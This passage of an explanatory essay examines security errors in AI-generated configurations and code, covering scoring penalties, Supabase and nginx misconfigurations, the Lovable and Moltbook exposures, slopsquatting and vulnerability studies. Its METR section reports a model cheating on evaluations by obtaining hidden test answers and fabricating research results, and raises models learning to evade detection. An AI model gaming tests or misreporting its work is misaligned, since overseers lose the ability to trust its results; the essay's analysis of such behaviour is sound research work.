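| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and some school exams do it. Kalai and colleagues propose two changes to how AI evaluations use these penalties. First, the question itself should state the confidence threshold and the penalty, so that a model can adjust how often it abstains. Second, the penalties should be added to the main benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare models, rather than to separate hallucination tests that few people consult. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine scored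 answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. One of the nine was SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's patch for a real software project passes unit tests.

In the 2026 version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues tested the proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave each model 4,326 factual questions, with and without a precaution in which the model answered twice, compared the answers and abstained if they disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the precaution lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would leave it out. When the question included a stated penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the precaution raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. The other three models showed the same pattern.

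Stating the penalty was not enough to stop the guessing. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

Evaluation scores differ from training rewards, but Kalai and colleagues argue that they still shape the product, even when no training step uses them directly, because developers use them to choose data, methods and finished models. That seems right, although their experiment compares two scoring rules without training a model under either. It also used short factual questions, where a model can easily answer "I don't know" instead. The equivalent for a coding assistant would be to leave a value blank or ask the user for it, but a test suite that needs a complete file would fail both responses.

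The threshold alone does not prevent insecure access rules. Suppose the user never gave the office's address range. If the model guesses a specific range, it will almost certainly be wrong, and the login test will fail. If it writes `0.0.0.0/0`, which allows every address, the test will pass. Even a perfectly calibrated model could therefore be nearly 100% confident of earning the point with the insecure rule, and even a penalty of 9 would not discourage that choice. Penalties discourage only errors that the grader detects, so the grader would also need a negative test, which checks that logins from outside the office are refused.

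### Passing by exploiting the scorer

In the examples so far, models passed incomplete tests without cheating. A model can also score well by interfering with the scoring or finding the answers. As models have become stronger, this has become a practical problem for the people who evaluate them.

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had introduced as its new flagship model (*GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026). METR ran the model on a suite of software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. On METR's standard set-up, Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated.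 In some runs, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers instead of solving the problem.

METR's time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated those runs. Counting them as failures, as METR usually does, gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the suite can measure reliably. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

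Under a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, and OpenAI probably had little influence on a finding this awkward for the company. OpenAI also acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card, as quoted by the trade publication R&D World.

None of this proves that training on checkable rewards caused the cheating. METR tested a finished model and did not trace the behaviour to any training stage. It also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. The behaviour is consistent with training that rewarded some outputs that passed by illegitimate means, which would have reinforced those means along with the honest ones.

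A lower rate of misconduct in a later model would not prove that it misbehaves less, either, because, as METR points out, the model might have learned to avoid detection. Wen and colleagues had a related problem with their much smaller model. When they tried a detector that looks for signs of wrong output in a model's internal activity, it did little better than chance, though it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

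Passing tests are weaker evidence that a configuration is correct if the assistant that wrote it could also read or change the tests. The reviewer should check whether it did.

### Do language models "optimize for plausibility over correctness"?

Critics of coding assistants often say that language models "optimize for plausibility over correctness". Researchers at OpenAI have said almost the same thing about pretraining. A diagram in the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues labels next-word prediction "Optimizes plausibility, not correctness". The dispute is over whether this description still fits an assistant after the later stages of training.

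In a popular example from early 2026, a programmer who posts as KatanaLarp compared SQLite, a widely used database engine written in C, with a version that a language model had rewritten in Rust. According to gu-log's *Your LLM Isn't Writing Correct Code* (2026), a blog post about the comparison, the rewrite compiled, passed all its tests and handled SQLite's file format correctly. Its documentation presented it as a drop-in replacement. KatanaLarp then timed a lookup by primary key, which fetches a single row by its unique identifier and is one of the most basic database operations. SQLite took 0.09 milliseconds and the rewrite took 1,815.43, or 20,171 times as long, according to FeedBagel's quotation of the original post, *Your LLM Doesn't Write Correct Code. It Writes Plausible Code.*

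The case shows that passing tests and a convincing description can hide a serious fault. It supports the slogan less well than the title suggests, because the timing doesn't imply that the lookup returned the wrong row, and even a compiler doesn't guarantee speed. Whether the rewrite was incorrect depends on the requirement. Anyone who wanted a replacement for SQLite surely wanted one of comparable speed, so by that standard it failed, but a test that only compares the returned rows would not detect this. A single project also can't show how often generated code has faults of this size.

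Defenders of current models can also cite part of the database example. Code that only looked like a database engine would not read and write another program's files correctly and pass a test suite. Developers now train coding models heavily on whether their code passes tests, which directly rewards working code, whatever it looks like. Wen and colleagues' comparison supports this argument, because correctness improved once the reward depended on all the tests. The general decline in hallucinations since the early models, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, also supports it.

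Developers can also use more than test results to check a large rewrite. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used AI agents to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig into Rust. The work included trial runs and adversarial review, in which a reviewer tries to find fault with the code. Willison's account is better evidence of how Sumner's process worked than of what the model would have produced without it.

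The slogan is accurate for pretraining, although imitating published code often produces working code. It is partly accurate for preference training, where the reward tracks correctness only as far as the raters can recognise it. The defenders are right about training on checkable rewards, but only for behaviour that the tests cover. If the tests don't check the speed of a lookup or the addresses a firewall should refuse, rewarding a passing score does not push the model away from what it learned about them in pretraining.

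## The errors generated configurations contain, and which checks they pass

Syntax errors rarely last long because tools reject files that do not parse. Seven other kinds of error can occur in a file that parses. They differ mainly in which of the reviewer's four remaining questions reveals them: do the settings exist, does the file deploy, does the intended use work, and does the configuration block everything else?

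### Invented settings

```hcl
resource "aws_instance" "reports" {
  ami           = var.image
  instance_type = "t3.micro"
  subnet        = aws_subnet.private.id
}
```

This Terraform code asks for a virtual server in a private part of the network. The last setting does not exist; the correct name is `subnet_id`. Khan, Wasif and colleagues (2025) mention this confusion in *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* as one that breaks nearly correct configurations. Checking whether the settings exist catches the error, since a validator can compare each name with the provider's list. If the name is right but its value refers to something that doesn't exist, such as a deleted subnet, the error appears at deployment.

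Wrong names inside an AWS permission policy are less likely to be caught. Terraform treats the policy as text, and AWS will store a policy that lists a nonexistent action. Suppose an assistant writes `s3:RemoveObject` where the real action is `s3:DeleteObject`. If the mistake is in an Allow statement, the program that needs to delete files fails and someone investigates. The same mistake in a Deny statement is harder to notice, because the line blocks nothing and no one's work is interrupted.

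### Real settings that have no effect

Suppose someone asks an assistant to stop the invoice program from deleting invoices, and the assistant adds this statement to the program's policy:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "s3:DeleteObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices"
}
```

Both names are real, but the action applies to files, and the resource is the bucket that holds them. The invoices have identifiers beginning `arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices/`, so the statement doesn't block any deletions until someone adds `/*` to the end of the resource. AWS accepts the policy, and the program reads and writes invoices as before, so the mistake shows only when someone deletes an invoice. Similarly, a PostgreSQL row security policy has no effect on a table with row security turned off.

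### Grants that are too broad

```sql
CREATE POLICY "Customers can view invoices"
ON invoices FOR SELECT
TO authenticated
USING (true);
```

This row rule is for Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases and lets web pages query them directly. The condition after `USING` decides which rows a user can see. Since `true` holds for every row, any logged-in customer can read every other customer's invoices. If anyone can register, restricting access to logged-in users adds little protection.

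Palmer (2025), in *CVE-2025-48757*, a technical description of a security flaw, warns against `USING (true)` on sensitive tables. The safer condition in his example is `(SELECT auth.uid()) = user_id`, which returns only the rows that carry the user's identifier. With either condition, customers who open their invoice page find their invoices. Testing reveals the difference only if someone logs in as one customer and requests another customer's invoices.

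### Missing protections

```sql
CREATE TABLE public.payments (
  user_id uuid,
  amount  numeric
);
```

Every line here is correct, but on many Supabase projects anyone could access this table. According to a Supabase changelog entry (2026), the default settings let several roles, including the one for visitors who have not logged in, read, add, change and delete rows in every new table of this kind. Tables created with a command like this one also start with row-level security (PostgreSQL's row rules) off, according to Palmer, while tables created in Supabase's dashboard start with it on. The omission shows up only when someone sends a request that the database should refuse, and a reviewer reading the file has to know the default to notice it.

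Supabase writes that the old default dates from a time when a person reviewed each change and turned on the protection. Coding assistants and scripts now create tables too, often without anyone reviewing them. Supabase therefore began making a safer setting the default for new projects on May 30, 2026, and scheduled the change for existing projects for October 30. Under the new default, web pages cannot access new tables until someone explicitly grants access. Existing tables keep their old grants.

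Under the new default, forgetting the grant breaks the intended use, which is much easier to notice. The error message names the role that lacks access and includes the command to grant it, which Supabase expects coding assistants to use to correct themselves. But if an assistant runs that command for visitors who have not logged in and does not also turn on row-level security, it recreates the open table. Supabase tells developers to treat the grant, row-level security and the row rules as a unit.

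### Rules that shadow or cancel one another

```nginx
location /admin/ {
    allow all;
    deny 198.51.100.0/24;
}
```

The web server nginx reads its allow and deny rules in order and applies the first one that matches. If `allow all` comes before the line that should block an abusive network, it matches every visitor, so nginx never reaches that line and the network gets in. Swapping the lines fixes the error. In an AWS permission policy, the equivalent Deny would work in either position, so a reader who knows only AWS could easily approve the faulty nginx rules.

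Other rules cancel each other regardless of order. PostgreSQL normally shows a user a row if *any* of the row rules that apply allows it. If an assistant adds a rule with `USING (true)` for a new staff page without limiting it to staff, the stricter rule already on the table no longer restricts anyone. The two rules may be in separate files, each of which looks right on its own. A database function marked `SECURITY DEFINER` can have a similar effect, because it runs with its owner's rights instead of the caller's, and PostgreSQL usually exempts a table's owner from the row rules. Adding that marker is a quick way to clear a permission error.

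### Outdated practices

```hcl
port       = 443
protocol   = "HTTPS"
ssl_policy = "ELBSecurityPolicy-2016-08"
```

These lines configure an AWS load balancer. The security policy they name dates from 2016 and still accepts versions 1.0 and 1.1 of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. The internet's main standards body formally retired both versions in 2021. Modern browsers choose a newer version, so visitors notice nothing. A reviewer can expose the problem by attempting a connection restricted to TLS 1.0, which should fail but succeeds. A model can easily learn such a value from years of published examples that were acceptable when they were written.

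Some outdated code fails much sooner. Khan and colleagues point out that cloud providers change their settings, shift default values and retire resource types. If the provider has removed a setting, the validator rejects it as it would an invented one. A changed default is harder to notice, because the same file can be safe under one version and unsafe under another.

Weak cryptography may pass all five questions. *GENSIAC* (Li, Grella and colleagues, 2025) lists it among nine security weaknesses of infrastructure code, with the old hash functions MD4 and SHA-1 as examples. A weak algorithm for storing passwords makes them easier to recover if someone steals the database, but it doesn't change who can log in, so an access test will not find it. The requirement therefore has to rule it out by name. The insecure Ansible request that Firouzi and colleagues describe also included the instruction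 to "encrypt it with SHA1". ChatGPT accepted this too, although SHA-1 is a hash function and cannot encrypt anything.

### Comments that describe a protection the code lacks

```yaml
# Allow SSH from the office network only
- proto: tcp
  ports: [22]
  cidr_ip: 0.0.0.0/0
```

Ansible ignores the comment and opens the port to everyone, so a test login from outside the office still exposes the error. But the comment can mislead a human reviewer, who may read the first line and see no need to work out the address range.

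Names and description fields can mislead in the same way. Palmer's example of a safe row rule has the name "Users can view their own todos". PostgreSQL would accept the same name on a rule with `USING (true)`, and a reviewer looking down a list of rule names would see no difference. (Li and colleagues also list "suspicious comments" as a weakness, but they mean comments that reveal a defect or missing feature. Those give a reviewer something to follow up.)

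### Why excess access is the hardest error to find

Invented names are often the easiest errors to catch because a program can check a file against a complete list of valid names without knowing what the file is for. It can't check permissions the same way, because there is no such list of who should be able to read, for example, a company's invoices.

Users also don't complain about excess access, because ordinary use never tests it. Several of the mistakes above break something in a rule that grants access but go unnoticed in one that denies it.

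Testing a few requests that should fail helps most with the largest errors. Any attempt from outside the office reveals a rule that allows `0.0.0.0/0`. If the assistant wrote the narrower `203.0.0.0/16`, a tester who picks an outside address at random has only about a 1 in 66,000 chance of choosing one that the rule wrongly admits. The tester needs to try addresses just outside the intended range, which requires knowing that range.

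### Invented names that someone has registered

Invented names are cheap to catch only while they remain unused. Terraform files can call modules, reusable packages of code that other people publish:

```hcl
module "invoice_bucket" {
  source = "example-cloud/secure-bucket/aws"
}
```

If an assistant invents a module, Terraform searches its public registry, finds nothing and stops. But an attacker can find out which names models tend to invent and publish a module under one of them, which security researchers call slopsquatting. Terraform then downloads the attacker's module and runs it with the engineer's permissions. The module may create the bucket the engineer wanted, correctly locked, so that every test of the bucket passes, and also create an administrator account for the attacker.

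The attack is harder on Terraform's registry than on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. Terraform's registry ties the first part of a module's name to a GitHub account, so the attacker must control that account. On PyPI, anyone can generally claim an unused name. Li and colleagues count downloading files without an integrity check as another weakness, but a checksum would not stop this attack, because it only confirms that the file is the one its publisher released, and here the publisher is the attacker. A reviewer has to find out who publishes the module and read its code to see what it does.

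### What the assistant cannot know from the repository

A repository, a project's collection of files, usually shows what a program does but seldom records who should be allowed to use it. The invoice program's code might show that it produces a monthly report, without showing whether an outside accountant may read that report.

The files may not show which data are sensitive, either. A column of email addresses could be public in a club's directory and confidential in a clinic's patient list. This affects the design of the tables as well as the rules, because row rules allow or block access to whole rows. Palmer points out that if one row holds both a public username and private payment details, a rule that lets visitors read the username also lets them read the payment details. He recommends separate tables, but an assistant needs information about which data are private to separate them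 correctly.

How much harm a setting does can depend on controls elsewhere. If a server's own firewall accepts SSH from every address but a company firewall in front of it blocks outsiders, the open rule does much less harm.

Li and colleagues note that many weaknesses in infrastructure code cannot be resolved without more information from the user. Their example is a script that creates a database account with the password `1234`. The script should refer to wherever the organisation keeps its passwords, and the assistant may have no way to find that location. But it could have asked or left a marked gap, so inserting a working but insecure password is still a generation error.

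One way to separate errors of generation from errors caused by missing information is to ask whether a competent engineer with the same request and files, and nobody to consult, could have avoided them. Such an engineer would have written `subnet_id` and put the nginx rules in the right order, but could not have guessed the office's address range. Better models and automatic checks can remove errors of generation, but someone who knows the missing information has to supply it.

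### Exposed data in applications built with Lovable

Lovable's product builds websites and applications from instructions in ordinary language. The applications run in the visitor's browser and typically query a Supabase database directly, using a key that is meant to be public and is included in the page sent to every visitor. Only the row rules therefore keep one user's data from other users and from strangers.

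In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025), Palmer reports that on March 20, 2025, he changed a query sent by Linkable, a site built with Lovable, and received its whole table of users, with about 500 email addresses. He and a colleague then wrote a script that opened the home pages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's showcase, recorded their database requests and altered each one to try to retrieve everything. In 170 projects, at least one request returned data it should not have. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and secret keys for other services. The script did not check pages that required a login, so it could have missed other exposed data.

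In April, Lovable added a security scan. According to Palmer, it checked only whether a table had a row rule, not whether the rule was correct, so a rule with `USING (true)` would have passed. When he retested Linkable on May 24, the row rules now seemed to work for logged-in users, but when he removed the part of the request that identified the user, he could read and write to the database freely. He added a record for himself with the payment status "paid", without paying.

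Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable, but an engineer at another company also found the problem, and in April he posted personal debts and home addresses that he had extracted from Lovable sites. The dispute is mainly over responsibility. NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the official US record of the flaw, labels it "disputed" because Lovable holds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. That position is hard to reconcile with Lovable's own publicity. *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes a thread in which Lovable told users that their sites were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", though it also suggested a human security review for sensitive data.

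Applications built with Lovable exposed data because their row rules were missing or inadequate, but how much the language model contributed is unclear. The model may have left out necessary rules, the platform may have set poor defaults, or customers may have connected databases without configuring them. In an initial email to Lovable, Palmer hypothesized that the cause was a combination of the last two. The design also left little margin for error. Alex Stamos, the security chief of SentinelOne, told Albergotti that one can correctly set up direct database connections for users, but that the odds of doing so are "extremely low".

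The problem continued after the 2025 disclosure. The German security firm Crissy Field examined 34,545 Lovable projects that used Supabase, collected between December 2025 and September 2026 according to KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026). Of these, 24,664 returned database records without a login. Some of those records, such as product listings, were probably meant to be public, so the 7,403 sites with readable email addresses better indicate the harm. Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* reports that one database held more than 1,000 passport records. Lovable replied that the study reflected a wider problem with how people set up Supabase.

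Some evidence supports that reply. In a review of its 2025 security work, Supabase (2026) concedes that row-level security can be complex for developers new to it. Origo's *Több mint 16 ezer adatbázis maradt nyitva* (2026) reports that the security company UpGuard found 16,326 Supabase databases with readable contents, and that UpGuard's researchers stressed this did not mean AI had built all the applications behind them. None of these counts compares AI-built applications with similar hand-written ones, so we cannot tell from them how much using AI added to the problem.

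### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had the same weakness. Its founder said publicly that he "didn't write a single line of code" and that AI had built it. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the cloud security company Wiz reports that researchers found the site's public Supabase key in its code within minutes. The database had no row rules, so the key let them read and change everything in it. It contained 1.5 million access tokens for agents' accounts, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages, some of which included users' OpenAI keys.

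Moltbook's team needed several attempts to complete the repair on the night of January 31, 2026. The team first secured three tables, then four more. Wiz found that strangers could still change posts, and edited one to prove it. After the team blocked that, Wiz found more open tables, including one with more than 29,000 email addresses. The team closed the last gap about three hours after Wiz's first message.

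The founder's statement is better evidence of AI authorship than exists for most of the Lovable sites. However, Wiz does not name the coding tool or reproduce the prompts, so its report does not show whether the founder asked for access rules or whether the assistant mentioned that they were missing.

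## How often generated code and configurations are insecure

The Lovable and Moltbook incidents show how much a missing access rule can expose, but not how often coding assistants leave one out. To measure that, researchers have to collect generated code, decide what counts as insecure and find something to compare it with. They have mostly done this for application code, which implements a program's features. There is less evidence on configurations, and it is more recent.

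### Application code, from Copilot to the models of 2026

The best-known figure comes from *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2022), in which Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot 89 coding scenarios. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), by Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, reports that they found vulnerabilities in around 40% of its outputs. The scenarios were ones where a security mistake was possible, so the figure doesn't measure how much of Copilot's code was insecure overall. The version tested is also now several generations out of date.

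Veracode, which sells tools for finding weaknesses in code, has run the same test on new models since 2025. According to its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), each task is a single function with part of its body removed and a comment describing what the missing part should do. The model can fill the gap in at least one secure and one insecure way, and the prompt doesn't mention security. The test has five tasks for each combination of four programming languages and four weaknesses, or 80 in all. Veracode's own scanner then checks the completed functions.

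In the first report, published in July 2025, models passed 55% of the tasks on average. The average was still 55% in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) and 56% that July. In October, Veracode (2026) reported an average of 62% across 18 models, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. Between July and October 2026, the share of tasks that produced vulnerable code fell from 44% to 38%. Almost all the code compiled in both rounds.

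The best score has hardly changed in a year. Veracode describes 73% as a record that beat a previous high of 68%, but Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier. The larger change is that ten models now score above 60%, compared with four in July. Only one model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Max, appears in both the July and October lists, and it scored 50% each time, so the higher average comes from newer models.

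The results vary far more between weaknesses than between models:

| Weakness | What goes wrong | Passed, July 2026 | Passed, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | The code uses a broken or risky algorithm | 87% | 87% |
| SQL injection | Text typed by a user becomes part of a database command | 83% | 84% |
| Cross-site scripting | Text from one user runs as a program in another user's browser | 15% | 18% |
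| Log injection | Text typed by a user forges entries in the program's log | 12% | 13% |

These percentages probably cover all of the well over a hundred models Veracode has tested, because the October column averages about 50%, not 62%. The newest models must do better on the difficult half of the test. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73%, which is about 58 of the 80 tasks. Only 40 tasks concern cryptography and SQL injection, so even if it passed all of those, it must have passed at least 18 of the other 40.

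In July, Veracode argued that models can learn to avoid SQL injection as a fixed pattern, but that avoiding cross-site scripting and log injection requires knowing where data came from, which a model can't tell from a single function. It called this an architectural limitation that more training data would not solve. In October, it attributed most of the overall gain to better results on cross-site scripting, which it called the easiest weakness to fix through pattern recognition. The two explanations conflict, and the October results are evidence against the first. A programmer who doesn't know where a value came from can still treat it as untrusted, so the test measures what a model does by default when it lacks that information.

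### What the Veracode figures can support

The test is consistent and uses current models, but it has only 80 tasks, so each is worth 1.25 percentage points. If we treat the tasks as a random sample of similar ones, a score of 73% has a 95% margin of error of about ±10 points. The difference between first place and sixth (68%) could easily be due to chance. Averages over many models are steadier, but they still depend on the same 80 tasks.

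Veracode doesn't check whether the completed function does its job. A model could pass by leaving out the database query, but a manual check of a small subset found this to be extremely rare. The company tested models directly, without the tools that let many current assistants run tests and revise their work, so a finished product might do better or worse.

Veracode also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Its chief security evangelist, Chris Wysopal, recommends a mid-priced model combined with Veracode's scanning over a leading model with no verification, but the announcement includes no test of that combination. This interest probably affects the scores less than it affects the advice, since the company has published both stagnant and improved results.

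The main limitation for someone reviewing a security configuration is the choice of weaknesses, since none of the 80 tasks involves writing a firewall rule, a permission policy or a row-level security rule.

### Code in real repositories

Studies of published code give lower rates. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub for comments such as "by ChatGPT" that credit an AI tool, and analysed 7,703 files with the scanner CodeQL. They found no recognised weakness in 87.9% of the files. The remaining 12% or so contained most or all of the 4,241 weaknesses they reported. The rate varied widely by language, from between 16% and 19% for Python to about 9% for JavaScript and between 3% and 7% for TypeScript.

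The 12% rate describes files that developers chose to keep and may have corrected first. People who credit ChatGPT in a comment may also differ from those who don't. Schreiber and Tippe ran the searches in February 2024, and more than nine in ten files credited ChatGPT, so the models are old. The study didn't compare the files with human-written code, so it can't show whether 12% is high. It also excludes most configurations, because Schreiber and Tippe removed files that CodeQL could not analyse as programs, including 5,134 JSON files and 629 YAML files.

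*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) used automatic detection to find AI-written code in the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories. Assistants had mostly written tests, documentation and routine glue code, while people still wrote most of the core logic and security-critical configurations. Some types of weakness were more common in the code attributed to AI. Nearly identical insecure templates also appeared in unrelated projects, as one would expect if many developers use a few models that produce similar code. Defects lasted longer where human review was shallow.

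### Comparisons with human-written code

The effect of using an assistant is hard to judge without comparing how often models and people make similar mistakes. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, made the largest direct comparison. They took 787,562 functions from open-source projects, gave each function's written description to three families of models, and ran the security scanner Semgrep on the human and generated versions.

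| Language | Human functions with a finding | Generated functions with a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 5.7% to 8.0% |
| Java | 3.0% | 6.1% to 19.6% |
| C | 8.9% | 6.7% to 9.4% |

In Java, every model did at least twice as badly as the human programmers. In Python, one model, Qwen2.5-Coder, almost matched them. In C there was little difference overall, but the human code had more of the most serious findings, mainly because people made more memory errors. The models' C code had more command injection and more errors in the timing of operations. Qwen's 6.7% figure for C is low partly because about 16% of its C outputs were empty or malformed, and a scanner can't find weaknesses in code it can't parse.

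The human functions came from established projects, where colleagues may have reviewed and repaired them, while the models had one attempt and were given only a description. This biases the comparison against the models. Counting per function favors them, though, because the generated functions were about half as long, so a model with the same rate per function as the human code has a higher rate per line.

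Most of the models in the main comparison are old. Improta and colleagues also ran a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks and got security findings on about a third. That rate isn't representative of ordinary work, because they drew the tasks from a collection of functions that had caused the most trouble in the main study.

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) used a different method and also found that the security gap depended on the programming language. It took code that developers had accepted into real projects and that was probably AI-generated, and compared it with similar human code. The two were alike in structure, but the generated code had more comments.

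### Generated infrastructure code and human templates

Shaw's August 2026 benchmark is the most informative study of configurations so far. Shaw ran the same scanners on model-generated and human-written files, so the two sets of results can be compared. Earlier evaluations, including one of Terraform code by Vargas and colleagues, reported counts only for models.

The benchmark has 100 deployment scenarios covering three large cloud providers and Kubernetes. Sixty are simple, such as a single storage bucket, and 40 combine networks, identities, databases and monitoring. Shaw tested nine models on them, two in more than one reasoning mode, for a total of 12 configurations. The models ranged from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small ones that run on a personal computer. The standing instructions asked for production-ready code from a "senior cloud infrastructure engineer" and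 did not mention security, although many of the scenarios did.

This produced 1,196 of a possible 1,200 files. The model reached its output limit on the other four. Shaw then ran the scanners Checkov, Trivy and KICS on the generated files and on 634 human-written templates from three public repositories. The scanners reported 38,803 findings in the generated files.

The main measure is the number of findings per declared resource. A declared resource is one item that the file asks for, such as a bucket, a server or a security group:

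density = (Checkov findings + Trivy findings + KICS findings) / declared resources

If a file declares a bucket and a security group, and the three scanners report five, four and three findings, the density is 12/2 = 6 findings per resource. An open port flagged by all three scanners counts as three findings, so a density of 6 doesn't mean six separate mistakes per resource. Findings in the human-written files are counted the same way, so the ratio between the generated and human-written densities is more meaningful than either number alone.

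### Why the files must match in size

Small files have much higher densities than large ones. In the human templates, the density was 4.51 for files with one resource and 1.10 for files with twenty or more.

Part of the reason is probably how Terraform describes cloud services. On AWS, settings such as a bucket's encryption rules and its block on public access can be separate resources. A file that defines only the bucket has one resource and several findings for missing protections. Adding those protections removes findings and adds resources, and both changes lower the number of findings per resource.

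An invented example shows how this can distort a comparison. Suppose a model and a group of engineers are equally careful, and both have the human densities of 4.51 for one-resource files and 1.10 for large files. If 80% of the model's files are small and 20% are large, its average density is:

0.8 × 4.51 + 0.2 × 1.10 = 3.83

If the engineers' files have the opposite mix, their average is:

0.2 × 4.51 + 0.8 × 1.10 = 1.78

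The model appears more than twice as bad, although it does exactly as well as the engineers at each size. In Shaw's data, the human files declared about 5 resources on average, the models' answers to simple scenarios about 3, and their answers to complex scenarios about 50. Shaw therefore compared generated and human files within size groups:

| Declared resources | Generated density divided by human density |
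|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 2.4 |
| 3 to 5 | 2.3 |
| 6 to 10 | 1.8 |
| 11 to 20 | 2.3 |
| 20 or more | 1.4 (not statistically significant) |

The ratio rises between the fourth and fifth groups, although Shaw describes it as falling steadily with size. The clearest difference is between files with a single resource and all the others.

With the groups combined, every model configuration has a density between 3.21 and 3.87 times the human one, and the overall density is 3.50 times the human one. This range is narrow for models that differ so much in ability, and Shaw concludes that switching to another leading model would not help much. The cause may be the public code that all the models learned from, as the SSH example in the section on pretraining suggests, but the benchmark didn't test that.

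Shaw also argues that reviewers pay too little attention to short generated files because these files look obviously correct, even though they have the largest relative gap. The warning is fair, but the ratio doesn't measure the total number of findings in a file. A file with fifty resources and a density near the human level may still have more findings than a file with one resource.

### Does reasoning make the configurations safer?

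Many models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Shaw tested two ways of getting Claude Opus 4.6 to do this. One was to add an instruction to think step by step. The other was to turn on extended thinking, a setting from the developer that gives the model a separate allowance of tokens for reasoning.

| Comparison on simple scenarios | Change in density | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
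| Standard to prompted reasoning | −1.3% | 0.238 |
| Standard to extended thinking | −13.2% | 0.012 |
| Prompted reasoning to extended thinking | −12.0% | 0.0013 |

On these figures, the instruction made almost no difference and extended thinking helped a little. GPT-5's density also fell by about 10% on simple scenarios when Shaw raised its reasoning effort, but that could be chance. On complex scenarios, Claude's density fell by a similar amount with extended thinking, but the result was not significant with only about 30 pairs of files.

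The evidence for this modest benefit is weak. When Shaw corrected for the many comparisons between configurations, no difference between the three Claude modes remained significant. The modes also differed in the randomness setting for choosing tokens, which was 0.2 for the first two and 1.0 for extended thinking, as the developer requires. In a separate statistical model in the same paper, the prompted mode's rate of findings was 27% below the standard mode's (*p* = 0.041), which is hard to reconcile with the claim that prompting provides no benefit.

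The model may have reasoned very little. With extended thinking on, it used a median of 29 reasoning tokens on simple scenarios, where a typical answer was 886 tokens long, and 151 on complex ones, where a typical answer was 18,533. That is about 3% and under 1% of the output. The experiment therefore didn't test what happens when a model examines each access rule at length. Even if the 13% reduction is real, it would only lower a ratio of 3.5 to about 3. Veracode's July report found a similarly small advantage in application code, where reasoning models passed 56% of tasks and other models 51%.

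### What weakens the comparison with people

Shaw classified 52 of the 100 scenarios as requesting an insecure state, such as a server with a public address and an "open SSH port". Another 33 requested a protection, and only 15 described a function without specifying any security requirements. A finding in the first group may show only that the model followed the request.

The first version of the paper wrongly described all the scenarios as purely functional. Lokesh Chauhan, an outside researcher, discovered the error by examining the published data, and Shaw corrected it. Chauhan's own classification agreed with Shaw's on 75 scenarios. The choice between them matters most for the group that would reveal what models do by default:

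| What the scenario specified | Ratio to human density, original classification | Ratio, outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| An insecure state | 3.72 | 3.73 |
| A protection | 2.39 | 3.38 |
| Only a function | 4.01 | 2.50 |
| All scenarios | 3.50 | 3.50 |

The function-only group contains 149 files under one classification and 103 under the other, spread over 12 configurations. Shaw accepts that these are too few to measure default behaviour. But even with the insecure requests excluded, every configuration had at least 2.4 times the human density under either classification.

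The human templates are also an imperfect baseline. They weren't written for the 100 scenarios, and many are curated examples rather than files from working systems. Their writers may have polished them for publication or deliberately kept them minimal, so they could bias the comparison in either direction. Three public repositories also can't represent infrastructure engineers in general, and a company's private files might be much worse.

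Counting errors also affect the size groups. Shaw warns that the software counted too few resources in the generated Kubernetes and CloudFormation files (CloudFormation is AWS's own infrastructure-as-code format), and therefore advises against comparing formats. It found an average of 1.15 resources per Kubernetes file and 29 findings per resource, compared with 4.6 findings per resource for Terraform. An undercounted file lands in the wrong size group. Many of these files were probably compared with single-resource human templates, which would inflate that group's ratio of 4.9. The overall ratio of 3.50 is higher than the ratios in the other five groups, so it depends heavily on the single-resource group.

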